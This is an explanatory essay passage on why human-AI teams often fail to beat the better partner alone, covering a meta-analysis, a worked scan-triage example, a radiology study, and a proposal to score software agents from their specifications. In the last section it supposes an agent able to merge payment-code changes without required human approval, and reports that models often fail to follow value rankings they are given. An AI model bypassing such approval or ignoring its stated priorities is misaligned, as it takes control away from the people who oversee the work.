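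### When two do worse than one

Even a large effect on trust wouldn't guarantee better joint results. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen human-AI result would beat a randomly chosen result from the better partner alone about 44% of the time.

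This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor with an AI may do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI. The experiments predate all current models, so the average may have changed. But AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, which would tend to make it harder for a combination to beat the AI alone.

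Shared priorities don't remove the problem. Suppose a doctor and an AI sort 100 scans into urgent and not urgent, and they agree exactly on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tumour. The AI is right about 90 scans and the doctor about 80. If their mistakes are independent, the results look like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
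| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the AI disagree about 26 scans. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, they get 85 scans right on average, five fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, they have to settle at least 19 of the 26 correctly. They need to know which of them is more reliable on which kind of scan, and they can't learn this from agreeing on how bad it is to miss a tumour.

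Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a related difficulty among real radiologists. In a study by Moehring, a highly capable AI tool produced no measurable improvement when radiologists used it. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they did not account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. Suppose a tumour initially seems as likely as not, and the radiologist and the AI each put the chance at 70% because of the same shadow. Treating these estimates as independent would raise the chance to 84%, but if they rest on exactly the same evidence, it should stay at 70%.

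Poelitz and colleagues connect the meta-analysis to a need for common ground. They also cite Berger and colleagues' 2025 argument that people and AI together can outperform either alone only if they get feedback on outcomes, the people learn from it, and both partners keep adapting. The doctor in the example can't learn when to defer to the AI without seeing the biopsy results. Lindley and colleagues' statistician and biologist had worked out each other's strengths, but the doctor and the AI lack that common ground.

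Closer alignment could even make the division of work worse. A user who sees that an assistant shares their priorities may stop checking its facts, although shared priorities don't make the assistant more accurate at tasks such as reading a medical certificate.

### Scoring a system before anyone uses it

All these studies need people to work with a system or at least look at its decisions. In *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, Metzger (2026) proposes scoring AI agents for software teams before they run, using their specifications, prompts and constraints. This would take much less effort than discovering mid-project that developers must review everything an agent does.

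Metzger defines alignment as how well an agent's scope, possible actions, outputs and constraints fit what people expect and what the project requires, rather than as a match in values. The proposed scores would draw partly on criteria from earlier research on what people want from agents, such as clarity about when the agent may act alone, when it must consult someone, and how to trace its errors. They would also use software design measures to judge whether an agent's job is too broad or too narrow. A tool would then check the specification against formal rules for the team's work.

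For example, a team may require a person to approve every change to its payment code. A static check could find that an agent's specification lets it merge such changes without approval. The check would be less likely to catch an agent that follows the rule but chooses quick fixes over more maintainable ones whenever a deadline is close, because that priority may not appear in the specification. Even if the specification ranks maintainability first, the agent may not do so in practice, since Mahajan and colleagues' experiments showed that models often fail to act on a ranking of values they are given.

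The proposal is a research plan with no results yet. Metzger intends to check whether different raters give the same agent similar scores, and whether those scores predict how well the team later works together. The second check could mislead if researchers count departures from the team's process as failures of collaboration. An agent whose specification contains the process rules would then probably score well on both measures, because both depend on those rules. A more independent test would compare the alignment scores with the number of defects that reach customers or the hours developers spend redoing the agent's work.
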